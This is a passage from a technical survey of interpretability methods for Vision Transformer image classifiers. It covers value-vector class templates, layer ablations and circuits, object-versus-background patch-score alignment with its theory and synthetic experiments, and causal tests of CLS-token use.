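The researchers chose these examples by inspection, so the lists don't show how common such groups are. If the vectors are numbered by their position in the weight matrix, the low numbers suggest that the groups are not rare. All seven ViT-B/16 examples come from the first 27 of 3,072 vectors, and the order of vectors in an MLP is arbitrary. But the groups are partly a product of the class head. If its templates for different spiders point in similar directions, any vector with a high logit for one spider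 will tend to have high logits for the others.

The attention version is more complicated because a layer combines patterns from several tokens. Its terms also clash with the usual ones. Here a "key" is a column of the matrix that computes an attention head's values, and a "value" is a row of the output matrix that follows. Each of the 12 attention heads in ViT-B/16 has 64 such pairs, which makes 768 per layer. The update of token $i$ is

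$$a_i = \sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\Big(\sum_j \alpha^{h}_{ij}\; k_{h,r}\cdot y_j\Big)\, v_{h,r}$$

where $\alpha^{h}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in attention head $h$. The coefficient in brackets is a weighted average of how well all the tokens match the key. A background token can therefore receive a value vector because a token on the zebra matched the key.

### How closely the values match the class templates

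The class-value agreement score measures whether a layer has a value vector similar to a given class embedding. Vilas and colleagues scale all value vectors and class embeddings to length 1, take their dot products and keep the highest one for each class. In the deeper blocks of every model except the pooled one, both attention and MLP layers scored significantly higher than those in a network with random weights. The MLP scores peaked higher than the attention scores, which Vilas and colleagues take as evidence that MLPs make stronger categorical updates.

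Part of the gap arises because an MLP layer has four times as many vectors as an attention layer. Its best match is therefore likely to be better by chance alone, but this advantage is small. For random vectors of 768 numbers, the highest dot product with a template would average about 0.11 among 768 vectors and 0.13 among 3,072.

More seriously, an attention layer's individual value vectors are partly arbitrary. Suppose an attention head has the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a token gives them coefficients of 3 and 1. The update is (3, 1). If the values are instead (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with the keys rotated to match, the coefficients become 2.83 and −1.41, and the update is still (3, 1). The two versions of the head produce the same output for every input, but the best match with a class template of (1, 0) is 1 in the first and 0.71 in the second.

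The same rotation would change what an MLP computes, because GELU acts on each coefficient separately. An MLP's individual value vectors are therefore meaningful in a way that an attention head's are not. Attention coefficients can also be strongly negative, so a value vector pointing away from "zebra" can raise the zebra logit, and a measure that keeps only the highest dot product misses this. The lower attention scores may therefore understate how well attention layers can write class templates. A fairer comparison would measure how much of each template lies within the 64 dimensions that an attention head can write to, because that amount does not depend on the choice of vectors.

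### Keys and values on real images

A value vector that resembles a class template has no effect unless tokens match its key. The key-value agreement rate accounts for this. For each token, Vilas and colleagues took the five keys with the highest coefficients, found the top five classes of each corresponding value vector, and checked whether the correct class was among them. If the classes were random, the check would succeed for about 2.5% of tokens when there are 1,000 classes and about 23% when there are 100, as in CIFAR-100.

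Attention layers had higher rates than MLPs in earlier blocks. MLP rates peaked in the second-to-last blocks, while attention rates peaked in the last blocks and generally reached a higher maximum. Attention thus promotes the correct class in more tokens, although its individual value vectors match the templates less well than those of MLPs.

In all models except the pooled one, the rate in the MLPs of the second-to-last blocks was significantly higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones. Most models also showed a smaller but significant difference in the deeper attention layers. Vilas and colleagues infer that the key-value mechanism meaningfully affects performance. The comparison alone can't establish this, since a clear photograph could produce both strong key matches and a correct answer. A direct test would be to delete the value vectors that promote the correct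 class and compare the loss of accuracy with that from deleting other vectors with equally high coefficients.

The last measure, compositionality, is based on whether the layer's top class is also the top class of one of its five most active value vectors. In the MLPs of the second-to-last blocks, there was such a match in 50% to 70% of cases, again leaving out the pooled model. A few strong value vectors therefore often determine, or at least agree with, the top class of the whole update. In attention layers, more than 70% of cases were composites, meaning that none of the five vectors matched, even in the last blocks, except in the CIFAR-100 model. Some of this difference could again come from the arbitrary choice of vectors within an attention head, which also affects the agreement rate.

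Vilas and colleagues conclude from these measures that attention generally makes weaker updates that begin earlier and reach more tokens, while MLPs make strong updates towards particular classes in the second-to-last blocks. The evidence is better for the timing than for the difference in strength.

The model with average pooling departs from the pattern on almost every measure. None of its value vectors agrees strongly with a template, and it relies little on individual key-value pairs. Vilas and colleagues tested only one such model, and they suspect that it spreads class information over many value vectors. This would suit a network that averages its patch tokens at the end, because small contributions from 196 tokens can add up to a clear result without any one token matching a template closely.

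### Attention supplies the CLS token, and MLPs may convert it

Glandorf and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Pruning by Block Benefit*, compare the two kinds of layer with newly trained classifiers instead of the model's own class head. Their goal is to make ViTs smaller by removing weights from the layers that contribute least. For layer $i$, they train a small classifier $h_i$ and measure how much the layer reduces the classification loss:

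$$\Delta\Psi_i = L\big(h_i(x_{i-1})\big) - L\big(h_i(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$ are the tokens before and after the layer. Because $x_i$ includes $x_{i-1}$, this measure avoids the ambiguity of the class similarity change rate. The researchers calculate it separately for the CLS token and the patch tokens.

In DeiT-S, a small ViT trained on ImageNet, the MLPs scored close to zero for the CLS token throughout the network, while attention layers almost always scored clearly positive. For patch tokens, MLPs helped more than attention, though both helped less in deeper layers. The last two MLPs scored near zero for both CLS and patch tokens.

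The CLS result agrees with the higher attention rates that Vilas and colleagues found for the CLS token. The result for the last MLPs seems to contradict theirs, since they found the strongest MLP updates in block 11, but the two studies measure different things. An MLP cannot bring in information from other tokens, but it can turn class information already in the token towards the class templates. This would raise the correct class's logit under the model's own head, even though a classifier trained for that layer might have decoded the information equally well before the MLP update. The large late changes that MLPs make to the CLS token are consistent with this explanation.

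Pruning may also have lowered the scores. Glandorf and Rosenhahn took these measurements while removing half of the network's weights. Their method leaves fewer weights in low-scoring layers, so a layer that scores poorly at first has less capacity to improve later. They also trained DeiT-S on food photographs without pruning it. Although the network had already been trained on ImageNet, layers beyond the sixth contributed almost nothing to classifying the food before this training. By the end, they contributed more than the early layers did. Late updates thus seem to be specific to the classes in the training data.

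Glandorf and Rosenhahn suggest that MLPs contribute little to the CLS token because it is only one of 197 tokens processed by the same weights. This explanation could hold in the middle of the network, but not for the last MLP, because in a CLS-based model that MLP's training signal comes entirely from the CLS token.

Studies of CLIP also find that attention provides most of the new information, though CLIP learns from captions and has no ImageNet class head. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports that attention layers add information to the CLS token and MLPs remove it. Intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent directions the tokens vary in, shows a matching trend, especially in layers 3 to 7. The MLPs at layers 9 and 11 instead increase the dimensionality, so late MLPs may do something different from earlier ones in CLIP too.

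*TraceCLIP* (2026) examines CLIP's patch tokens in the final block. In the ViT-B/16 version, the attention output alone identified image regions with 48.9% accuracy, compared with 15.7% for the tokens entering the block and 0.4% for the MLP output alone. The MLP may still be useful, because its output is a correction to the stream and can improve a token without identifying anything by itself.

### Removing layers from the end

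A layer's direct share of the class logit is easier to interpret when the layers after it are removed first. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) replaced each layer's contribution with its average over the dataset, starting with the last layer and working backwards. By the time they removed a layer, all later layers were already constant and couldn't use or compensate for its output, so the removal had only a direct effect.

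For a standard ViT this is close to a class-head readout with a correction. After removing everything beyond block $b$, the head receives

$$x_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{b} + \sum_{l=b+1}^{12}\left(\bar a^{\,l} + \bar m^{\,l}\right)$$

where the bars mark averages over images. The added vector is the same for every image, and it moves the token towards the region that the head saw in training. It can cancel an advantage that all early tokens give to one class, as the offset in the tuned lens does, but it cannot turn information into a different direction.

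In models trained on ImageNet, including DeiT, accuracy declined gradually as layers were removed and reached zero only after more than half were gone. In CLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on other images, removing only the last few layers reduced accuracy to zero. The gradual decline in DeiT is consistent with the late rise in the accuracy of the ordinary CLS readout.

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained models encode useful features redundantly across layers. The gradual decline could also occur without redundancy. Suppose five late layers each detect a different part of the animal, and each adds 2 to the lead of "zebra" over "horse". Removing three of them still leaves a lead of 4, so the answer remains correct.

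Their analysis of individual components supports redundancy more directly. They split the last ten layers of DeiT into 65 components (60 attention heads and 5 MLPs) and found that many of them encode the same features. They described each component by the class embeddings along which its output varied most across images. For one randomly chosen component, these were wardrobe, medicine cabinet, window shade, desk, barbershop, refrigerator, library, shoji screen, bathtub and dining table. This component apparently separates indoor scenes from other images rather than promoting one class. Vilas and colleagues found similar groups in single value vectors.

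Removing selected components changed the network's decisions as expected. The researchers used Waterbirds, a set of images showing birds against land or water, often the wrong background for the species. They chose the ten components most associated with location but not with birds, and replaced their outputs with averages. DeiT's average accuracy rose from 87.4% to 91.3%, and its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 73.3% to 81.5%. These components had been adding background evidence that worked against the correct answer.

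### Routes through other layers

Balasubramanian and colleagues leave indirect contributions, in which one layer acts through another, to future work. Żukowska and colleagues include them by treating the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each connection carries one component's output to a later component or to the logits. For a ViT with 12 blocks and 12 attention heads per layer, their rules give about 2,000 connections. Of these, 157 lead straight to the logits and correspond to the direct contributions, and the rest are indirect.

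To find the connections that matter for a class, the researchers use pairs of images. One shows the object, and in the other an image generator has replaced it with plausible background. They replace the signal in one connection at a time with the signal from the second image, and discard the connection if the target's logit difference hardly changes.

In a supervised ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the target class. Accuracy was measured only on images of that class, so it does not test whether the reduced network would also reject images of other classes. The selection also favours connections that carry information about the object, since the background is the same in both images and produces little difference.

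The small circuits can be consistent with the redundancy that Balasubramanian and colleagues describe, because a network can contain several routes that are each sufficient for the same answer. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with different images of the same class, the circuits overlapped by 60% to 80% (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). They interpret the connections that weren't shared as alternative routes to the same answer. A connection missing from one circuit may therefore still contribute to the logit in the intact network.

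## When patch scores point to the object and when to the background

In convolutional networks, maps of class evidence from the last layers usually line up with the object of the predicted class. Researchers who apply the class head to ViT patch tokens have mostly expected the same, for example that patches on an elephant have higher "elephant" logits than the patches around it. *The Explainability Illusion* tests 25 image classifiers and finds that this holds for most of them, but in four the object scores lower than the background in at least 85% of images.

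### The alignment fraction

The measurement needs images with an outline of the labelled object. A patch counts as an object token if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline, and as a background token otherwise. Let $M$ be the set of object tokens among the $N$ patch tokens, and $s_c(i)$ the logit of the correct class $c$ in patch $i$. The object score and the background score are the two averages

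$$S_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_c(i), \qquad S_{\text{bg}} = \frac{1}{N-|M|}\sum_{i \notin M} s_c(i)$$

The alignment fraction A is the share of images in which $S_{\text{obj}}$ is greater than $S_{\text{bg}}$. The paper calls a network aligned if A is at least 66.7%, inverted if A is below 33.3%, and "unexplainable" in between. These limits divide the scale into three equal parts. If the logits had no relation to the object's position, A would be about 50%.

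A does not depend on the size of the difference, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10. A value near 50% can therefore come from flat maps or from a mixture of clearly aligned and clearly inverted ones. Averaging can also hide a single high-scoring patch. If four object patches score 3, one background patch scores 9 and five others score 1, the averages are 3 for the object and about 2.3 for the background, so the image counts as aligned even though its highest score is in the background.

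### Nineteen aligned classifiers and four inverted ones

The researchers used PartImageNet++, a collection of ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects' parts. They read each classifier at the last block whose patch tokens affect the training loss, which is the second-to-last block for most classifiers and the last for DINOv2. The table shows 12 of the 25 classifiers, with accuracy measured on the same photographs.

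| Classifier | A, second-to-last block | A, last block | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-1k only | 98.7% | 98.8% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.8% | 98.2% | 93.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 97.5% | 94.5% | 89.1% |
| DeiT-B | 92.2% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 70.5% | 70.5% | 82.2% |
| DINOv2-L | – | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| DINOv2-L with registers | – | 41.1% | 93.2% |
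| ViT-B/32, sharpness-aware | 14.4% | 9.8% | 89.1% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware | 6.4% | 11.2% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | 4.1% | 4.5% | 78.9% |
| DeiT-S | 1.4% | 2.2% | 90.6% |

The other 13 are all aligned, with A between 75.6% and 98.6%. That makes 19 aligned classifiers, two unexplainable ones and four inverted ones.

Two of the inverted networks come from sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. Ordinary training lowers the loss $L(w)$ at the current weights $w$. The sharpness-aware version lowers the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

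$$\min_w \; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

At each step, sharpness-aware training temporarily shifts the weights to approximate the nearby point with the highest loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Nothing in this procedure refers to patch tokens, yet A is 6.4% for the sharpness-aware ViT-B/16 and 98.7% for a ViT-B/16 trained on the same 1,000 classes without it. The two networks may also differ in other parts of their training, such as data augmentation (random changes to the training images), so the method may not explain the whole gap.

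Inversion is not a property of the DeiT family, because the tiny and small versions are inverted but the base version is aligned. Small size doesn't cause it either, because A is 98.4% for ViT-S/16, which has the same dimensions as DeiT-S.

In the early blocks of ViT-B/16, alignment does not clearly differ between object and background patches. Over the later blocks, alignment becomes increasingly higher for object patches than for background patches.

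Contrastive image-text models such as CLIP show the opposite tendency. Their patch score is the cosine similarity between a projected patch token and the embedding of a sentence such as "a photo of a zebra". All 26 models in the paper's main comparison are inverted, with A between 1.5% and 22.5%. The model with the highest A was trained with the SigLIP loss, which treats each image-caption pair separately. So inversion does not require the more usual loss, which compares all the pairs in a batch.

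### Accuracy, token length, registers and depth

The accuracies in the table don't suggest that inverted maps come from poor classifiers. The sharpness-aware ViT-B/16 is slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, and DeiT-S is more accurate than ViT-S/16 (90.6% compared with 88.3%). These networks score higher here than on ImageNet's validation images (93.1% compared with 86.6% for the largest DINOv2 model, for instance). The photographs may be easier, or the networks may have seen them in training, so A could be somewhat different on new images.

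Token length is not the cause either, since the four networks stay inverted when cosine similarity replaces the logit. The average scores behind that check also show that the four cases are not alike:

| Classifier | Logit, object | Logit, background | Cosine, object | Cosine, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | −4.73 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| DeiT-Ti | −2.99 | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.002 |
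| ViT-B/32, sharpness-aware | −10.09 | −8.87 | −0.33 | −0.29 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware | −10.07 | −8.33 | −0.35 | −0.30 |

In the DeiT models, background tokens are almost at a right angle to the correct class's template, while object tokens point away from it. In the two sharpness-aware models, both groups point away from it by nearly the same angle. This similarity could come from a component that many class embeddings share, which could also partly explain why the gap between object and background is smaller in these models. Subtracting each token's average logit would show whether this is the case, but the paper's controls don't include it.

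Registers, the extra learned tokens that hold no patch, are another candidate. Without them, many ViTs reuse some background tokens to store information about the whole image, and those tokens become unusually long. If this storage made the background score high, networks without registers should be inverted and networks with them aligned. But most of the aligned classifiers have no registers. The four sizes of DINOv2, which exist in both forms, show no consistent effect:

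| DINOv2 size | A without registers | A with registers |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| Base | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| Large | 63.5% | 41.1% |
| Giant | 75.6% | 96.8% |

Models with registers have a higher A than those without in three of the four sizes, and a much lower A in the fourth. Each entry is a separately trained network, so the changes of more than 20 points in the two largest sizes might be due as much to differences between training runs as to the registers.

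The choice of block matters less. The researchers read 17 of the classifiers after each of the last two blocks, and none changed regime. The largest change was from 98.4% to 88.0%, in a version of ViT-B/16 with a different training recipe. The last block's patch tokens therefore stay in the same regime as the previous block's, even though the loss does not directly constrain them.

### Animals and other objects in DINOv2-L

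The 63.5% for DINOv2-L without registers is an average over two groups of classes that behave differently. When the researchers separated animals from everything else, they found a different regime for each group at each of the last two blocks:

| Block | Animals | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last | inverted | unexplainable |
| Last | leaning towards unexplainable | aligned |

The last block of DINOv2-L gives good maps for vehicles and tools but unreliable ones for dogs, so someone who tested it only on vehicles and tools might trust its dog maps too. Both groups also move towards alignment within a single block, so DINOv2-L lacks the stability that the other 17 classifiers show between these two blocks.

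### Squares hidden in noise

Photographs and training recipes differ in too many ways to show what produces inversion, so the researchers also trained small ViTs on artificial images. Each image has 20 by 20 colour pixels of random noise. A square of 8 by 8 pixels, the object, replaces the noise at a random position. For class $c$, the square's 192 colour values are

$$x = \mu_c + \gamma B z + \epsilon$$

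where $\mu_c$ is a fixed pattern for the class, $Bz$ adds random variation along 38 fixed directions, $\gamma$ sets the strength of that variation, and $\epsilon$ is further noise. The background doesn't depend on the class. It differs in this from a photograph, where savannah grass is evidence for "zebra". If a background token contains information about the class here, attention must have brought it from the object.

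The most influential setting was the object-to-background noise ratio. It compares how strongly the colour values vary in the object $x$ and in the background $n$:

$$\text{ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)/\dim(x)}{\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(n)/\dim(n)}}$$

The trace (Tr) is the sum of the variances of the individual colour values, and dim is the number of these values. At a ratio of 10, the square varies much more than the noise around it, and at 0.1 much less. At 1, the two vary equally, which makes the square harder to find.

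The researchers trained 198 classifiers, one for each combination of 11 ratios from 0.01 to 20, 10 or 20 classes, three values of $\gamma$ and three random seeds, which fix the starting weights and other random choices in training. Each network has 12 blocks and cuts the image into 100 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. Every training step used newly generated images, over 61 million per network, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorizing examples.

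Low ratios mostly led to aligned maps and high ratios to inverted ones, while ratios near 1 tended to give maps in the unexplainable range. The trend was sharper with 10 classes than with 20. It also appeared in a harder version of the task, in which each class had its own directions of variation. Almost all the classifiers at the high and low ends reached nearly 100% accuracy, so the networks with inverted maps had learned the task.

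The ratio affects how likely each regime is, but it doesn't determine which one a network ends up in. In one low-ratio setting, where most networks are aligned, one of the three seeds gave maps that were at least partly inverted. In another setting, some seeds produced different regimes for different groups of classes, much as in DINOv2-L. Contrastive models trained on similar images also varied by seed, and in one setting each of the three seeds ended in a different regime.

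The trend is hard to apply to real classifiers. Those in the first table all classify the same kinds of photograph, so a ratio measured on the photographs can't explain why ViT-S/16 is aligned and DeiT-S is inverted. Augmentation might change the effective ratio during training, but the experiments with artificial images don't test this.

### One optimal classifier with three kinds of map

Even when an inverted network is highly accurate, training may have missed a better solution with an aligned map. *The Explainability Illusion* addresses this possibility with a problem small enough to solve exactly.

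An image in this problem is a row of $N$ numbers. One position, chosen at random, holds an object, and the others hold background numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. An object of class $i$ is a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Let $f_i$ be the density of the object numbers of class $i$ and $f$ the density of the background numbers. The evidence that the number $z_n$ at position $n$ gives for class $i$ is

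$$\ell_{i,n} = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{f_i(z_n)}{f(z_n)}$$

The second fraction is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the number is as an object of class $i$ than as background. The object could be anywhere, so the best possible classifier adds the evidence over all positions:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(\log v_i + \beta_i\big), \qquad v_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_{i,n}$$

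The constant $\beta_i$ depends on how common the class is and on $\sigma_i$. No classifier can reach a lower average cross-entropy loss on these images.

A transformer with one attention layer can compute this rule exactly. The researchers chose its weights by hand, with one free number $\alpha$:

1. Each patch token starts as $(1, \ell_{1,n}, \ldots, \ell_{K,n})$, with one entry per class after the initial 1. The CLS token starts as $(1, 0, \ldots, 0)$.
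2. Attention gives all $N+1$ tokens equal weight, and the value matrix multiplies the average by $(N+1)\alpha$. Every token thus receives the same update, which is $\alpha v_i$ in the entry for class $i$.
3. The layer adds this update to the token. The class entry becomes $\alpha v_i$ in the CLS token and $\ell_{i,n} + \alpha v_i$ in patch token $n$.
4. The head divides the entry by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$.

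The resulting logits are

$$\text{CLS token: } \log v_i + \beta_i \qquad\qquad \text{patch } n\text{: } \log\!\left(v_i + \frac{\ell_{i,n}}{\alpha}\right) + \beta_i$$

The factor $\alpha$ cancels in the CLS token but not in a patch token. The patch's own evidence was already in the residual stream before attention multiplied anything by $\alpha$, but the class head still divides that evidence by $\alpha$.

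Take four patches, with evidence of 8 for the correct class in the object patch and 1 in each of the three others, so that $v = 11$, and let $\beta = 0$:

| $\alpha$ | CLS token | Object patch | Each background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log 11 = 2.40 | log 19 = 2.94 | log 12 = 2.48 | aligned |
| −2 | log 11 = 2.40 | log 7 = 1.95 | log 10.5 = 2.35 | inverted |
| 100 | log 11 = 2.40 | log 11.08 = 2.41 | log 11.01 = 2.40 | almost flat |

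With $\alpha = -2$, attention adds −22 to every token, and the head converts negative entries into positive class scores. The CLS token holds −22 and scores 11. The object patch holds 8 − 22 = −14 and scores 7, while a background patch holds −21 and scores 10.5. The object patch has the most evidence for the class but scores lowest, because that evidence is positive and positive entries lower the class score.

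Under the theorem, the object scores higher than the background on average over images of a class for every $\alpha > 0$, and lower for every $\alpha \le -1$. As $|\alpha|$ grows, the difference shrinks to zero in every image. The theorem excludes values between −1 and 0 because the logarithm can be undefined there. For the object patch above, $\alpha = -0.5$ would require taking the logarithm of 11 − 16 = −5.

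The proof compares the object number $x$ with one background number $y$ in the same image. Let $D(x,y)$ be the difference between their patch logits and $R(z)$ the likelihood ratio $f_i(z)/f(z)$, so that the object's density is $R(z)f(z)$. Exchanging $x$ and $y$ reverses the sign of $D$. With the other patches held fixed, this allows the average difference to take a symmetric form:

$$\iint R(x) f(x) f(y)\, D(x,y)\,dx\,dy = \frac{1}{2}\iint f(x)f(y)\,\big(R(x)-R(y)\big)\,D(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

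For positive $\alpha$, the number with the higher likelihood ratio has the higher patch logit, so $R(x)-R(y)$ and $D(x,y)$ have the same sign and their product is never negative. For $\alpha \le -1$, their signs are opposite. The average is therefore positive for positive $\alpha$ and negative for $\alpha \le -1$, unless the class has the same distribution as the background. A single image can still give the opposite sign, for example when the object happens to look like background.

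The logarithm in the head is unusual, since a real class head is linear, but the regimes don't depend on it. Without it, the patch scores in the example are 19 and 12 for $\alpha = 1$ and 7 and 10.5 for $\alpha = -2$, so their ranking stays the same. The linear head also picks the same class for every token and loses only the exact probabilities.

All these networks produce the same CLS logits for every image, so they have the same loss. An inverted map therefore doesn't prove a defect, and a lower loss is no reason to expect an aligned map.

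### High class ranks in an inverted map

Vilas and colleagues found that the class head ranks the correct class first in more than half of the final patch tokens, which may seem hard to square with inverted maps. But they compared classes within one patch, whereas A compares patches for one class. The example with $\alpha = -2$ can satisfy both descriptions. Add a rival class with evidence of 2 in the object patch and 1 in each of the others, 5 in total:

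| Patch | Correct class | Rival class |
|---|---|---|
| Object | log 7 = 1.95 | log 4 = 1.39 |
| Each background patch | log 10.5 = 2.35 | log 4.5 = 1.50 |

The correct class ranks first in all four patches, so the identifiability rate is 100%, but the logit for that class is lowest on the object.

The two studies also looked at some similar networks. ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and the MIIL model in the earlier study have the same names as classifiers for which A is at least 93.8% after the last block, although the trained weights may differ. In ViT-B/32, object tokens have a higher identifiability rate, as expected of an aligned network. It is less certain that they also have a higher rate in DeiT-S. The correct class has an average logit of −4.73 on the object in that model, so it probably ranks low in many object tokens, but confirming this would require the logits of the other classes.

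### What might favour the background

The theorem shows that inverted solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Its model has a single attention layer and hand-picked weights, and its tokens need one more dimension than there are classes. For ImageNet that would be 1,001 dimensions, while ViT-B/16 tokens have 768. The theorem also doesn't explain why DeiT-S is inverted and DeiT-B is aligned, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

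Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) suggest a possible mechanism in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*. They trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k and measured the cosine similarity between each patch token and the CLS token. The most similar patch lay inside the object's bounding box in only 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional ResNet, for which they used the average of all positions in place of the CLS token. Adding registers left the ViT's figure almost unchanged, at 41.5%.

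Shi and colleagues call their explanation "lazy aggregation". Image labels don't include the object's location, background patches usually outnumber object patches, and attention connects every patch with every other. The network can therefore spread information about the object into the background and use the background tokens to represent the whole image. As evidence, they report that limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-S raised the share of images with the most similar patch inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, while accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

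Another of their experiments supports only part of this account. Masking more than half of the image's patches, starting with those most similar to the CLS token, did not reduce accuracy, but masking the least similar ones reduced it sharply. Background tokens may well receive information from the object, but the network can evidently recognize the object without the background.

Similarity to the CLS token also differs from the class logit. The CLS token can contain much besides the direction of the correct class's template, and a single outlying patch determines where the maximum lies. This may be why one ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k favours the background by CLS similarity, while another is aligned in 98.7% of images by the class logit. If unrestricted attention and labels without locations were enough to invert a logit map, most of the 25 classifiers should be inverted. Lazy aggregation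 may contribute to inversion in some networks, but it can't by itself explain why DeiT-S and DeiT-B differ.

### Checking a network before using its maps

Since neither accuracy nor architecture predicts the regime, the only safe course is to measure it for the network at hand. The check needs no training:

1. Collect about 200 images of the kind that the maps are meant to explain, with an outline of the object in each. With $n$ images, the standard error of A is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$, which for 200 is at most 3.5 percentage points.
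2. Apply the readout with the same block, normalization and score as in the planned maps, and calculate $S_{\text{obj}}$, $S_{\text{bg}}$ and A.
3. Repeat the calculation for separate groups of classes, with enough images in each, because an overall value can hide a split like the one in DINOv2-L.
4. Look at the size of the differences as well as their sign, and see whether the result survives when each token's average logit over all classes is subtracted.

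An A near 100% supports reading high scores as the object's location. When A is near 0%, the maps locate the object just as consistently, but low scores mark it. Around 50%, neither reading is safe unless separate groups of classes are clearly aligned or inverted. The check needs repeating whenever the network is retrained, because a new random seed alone sometimes changed the regime in the experiments with artificial images.

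## Whether the network uses the class information that the readout finds

In a classifier whose head takes only the CLS token, replacing every patch token after the last block has no effect on the prediction. Yet the class head ranks the correct class first in 67% of those tokens in the ViT-B/16 that Vilas and colleagues tested. So a token can hold class information that is easy to read but that the network never uses again. Tokens in earlier blocks can still affect the prediction, so researchers have to change them and measure the effect on the output to find out whether the network uses their class information.

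### Decoding, alignment and use

Claims about the class information in a token can mean different things, and each meaning has its own test:

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The class can be decoded from the token | Train a linear probe | The probe is accurate on new images |
| The token is aligned with the class embedding | Apply the model's own class head | The correct class ranks high |
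| Later layers depend on the token | Replace or delete the token and run the remaining layers | The final prediction changes |

Alignment implies decodability, because the class head is itself a linear classifier of the normalized token. Decodability doesn't imply alignment, because a probe can use a direction that has no effect on the class head's scores or that raises the score of another class. Neither property implies that later layers depend on the token. Later layers can also use a token that has neither property, because an attention head can make the token's content align more closely with a class template as it moves that content to the CLS token.

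Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims of this kind using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations in observed data, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Probes and class-head readouts give evidence of association, so they do not show that the network depends on the class information, which is a claim about interventions.

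Joshi and colleagues discuss language models, in which a probe can read a property accurately even though pushing the model along the same direction doesn't reliably change its behaviour. This may happen because the token and the output share a common cause, such as an earlier layer. In a ViT, the patch tokens are an obvious candidate because they supply class information to the CLS token in block 6 and again in block 12. The CLS token after block 6 could therefore predict the final label without contributing to it.

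An intervention can also miss the question if its outcome is another probe. Sanghavi, whose probes read each patch's distance from the camera, removed from every token $x$ the direction $\hat w$ that the probe uses:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

The probe's error rose by between 49% and 165%, depending on the layer, while removing random directions usually made little difference. But $\hat w \cdot x' = 0$ for every patch, so the probe then outputs the same constant for all of them, whether or not the network uses distance. A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $\hat w$, so removing it should have little effect on the probe. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment shows that the direction matters for the probe, not that it matters for classification.

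Removing the zebra direction from a middle token makes the class head's zebra logit for that token constant by construction. A researcher can only tell whether later layers depended on that direction by checking the zebra logit of the final CLS token.

### Shuffling CLS tokens between images

The January 2026 lab note *Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used* tests whether the network's output depends on the class information in the CLS token. The researcher processed images in random batches of 128. At one chosen layer, he or she randomly shuffled the CLS tokens among the images in the batch, left the patch tokens in place, and ran the remaining layers as usual. For example, those layers might process the patch tokens from an image of a zebra with the CLS token from an image of a piano.

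On average, the shuffle returns only one CLS token per batch to its own image, so it removes nearly all the information the CLS tokens carry about their images. It also disrupts the network less than setting the token to zero, because each replacement comes from a real photograph at the same depth. Later layers therefore receive the usual kind of CLS token, although its combination with the patch tokens is new.

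The five pretrained models differ in what their heads take as input:

| Model | Input to the classifier |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CLS token |
| BEiT-B | CLS token, depending on settings |
| DeiT-B with distillation | CLS token and distillation token, with their class scores averaged |
| DINOv2-B | CLS token joined to the average of the patch tokens |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | average of the patch tokens |

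In all five, probes found more label information in the CLS token at deeper layers. But shuffling affected the accuracy of the final output only when it was done in the last layers.

In DeiT and DINOv2, the head could use its other inputs instead, so the researcher repeated the test without the distillation token's scores in DeiT and without the patch average in DINOv2. Removing the patch average lowered DINOv2's accuracy by roughly the same amount wherever the shuffle took place, whereas removing the distillation token's scores lowered DeiT's accuracy only when the shuffle was in the later layers. When only the CLS token was read, shuffling at the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, which confirms that the procedure removes the information it should.

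The extreme case is CLIP, which was trained using the CLS token but is tested here with a classifier that takes only the patch average. Shuffling never had much effect. Yet a probe on the final CLS token was more accurate than the classifier, so the class was easier to decode from a token that the classifier does not use than from the patch average.

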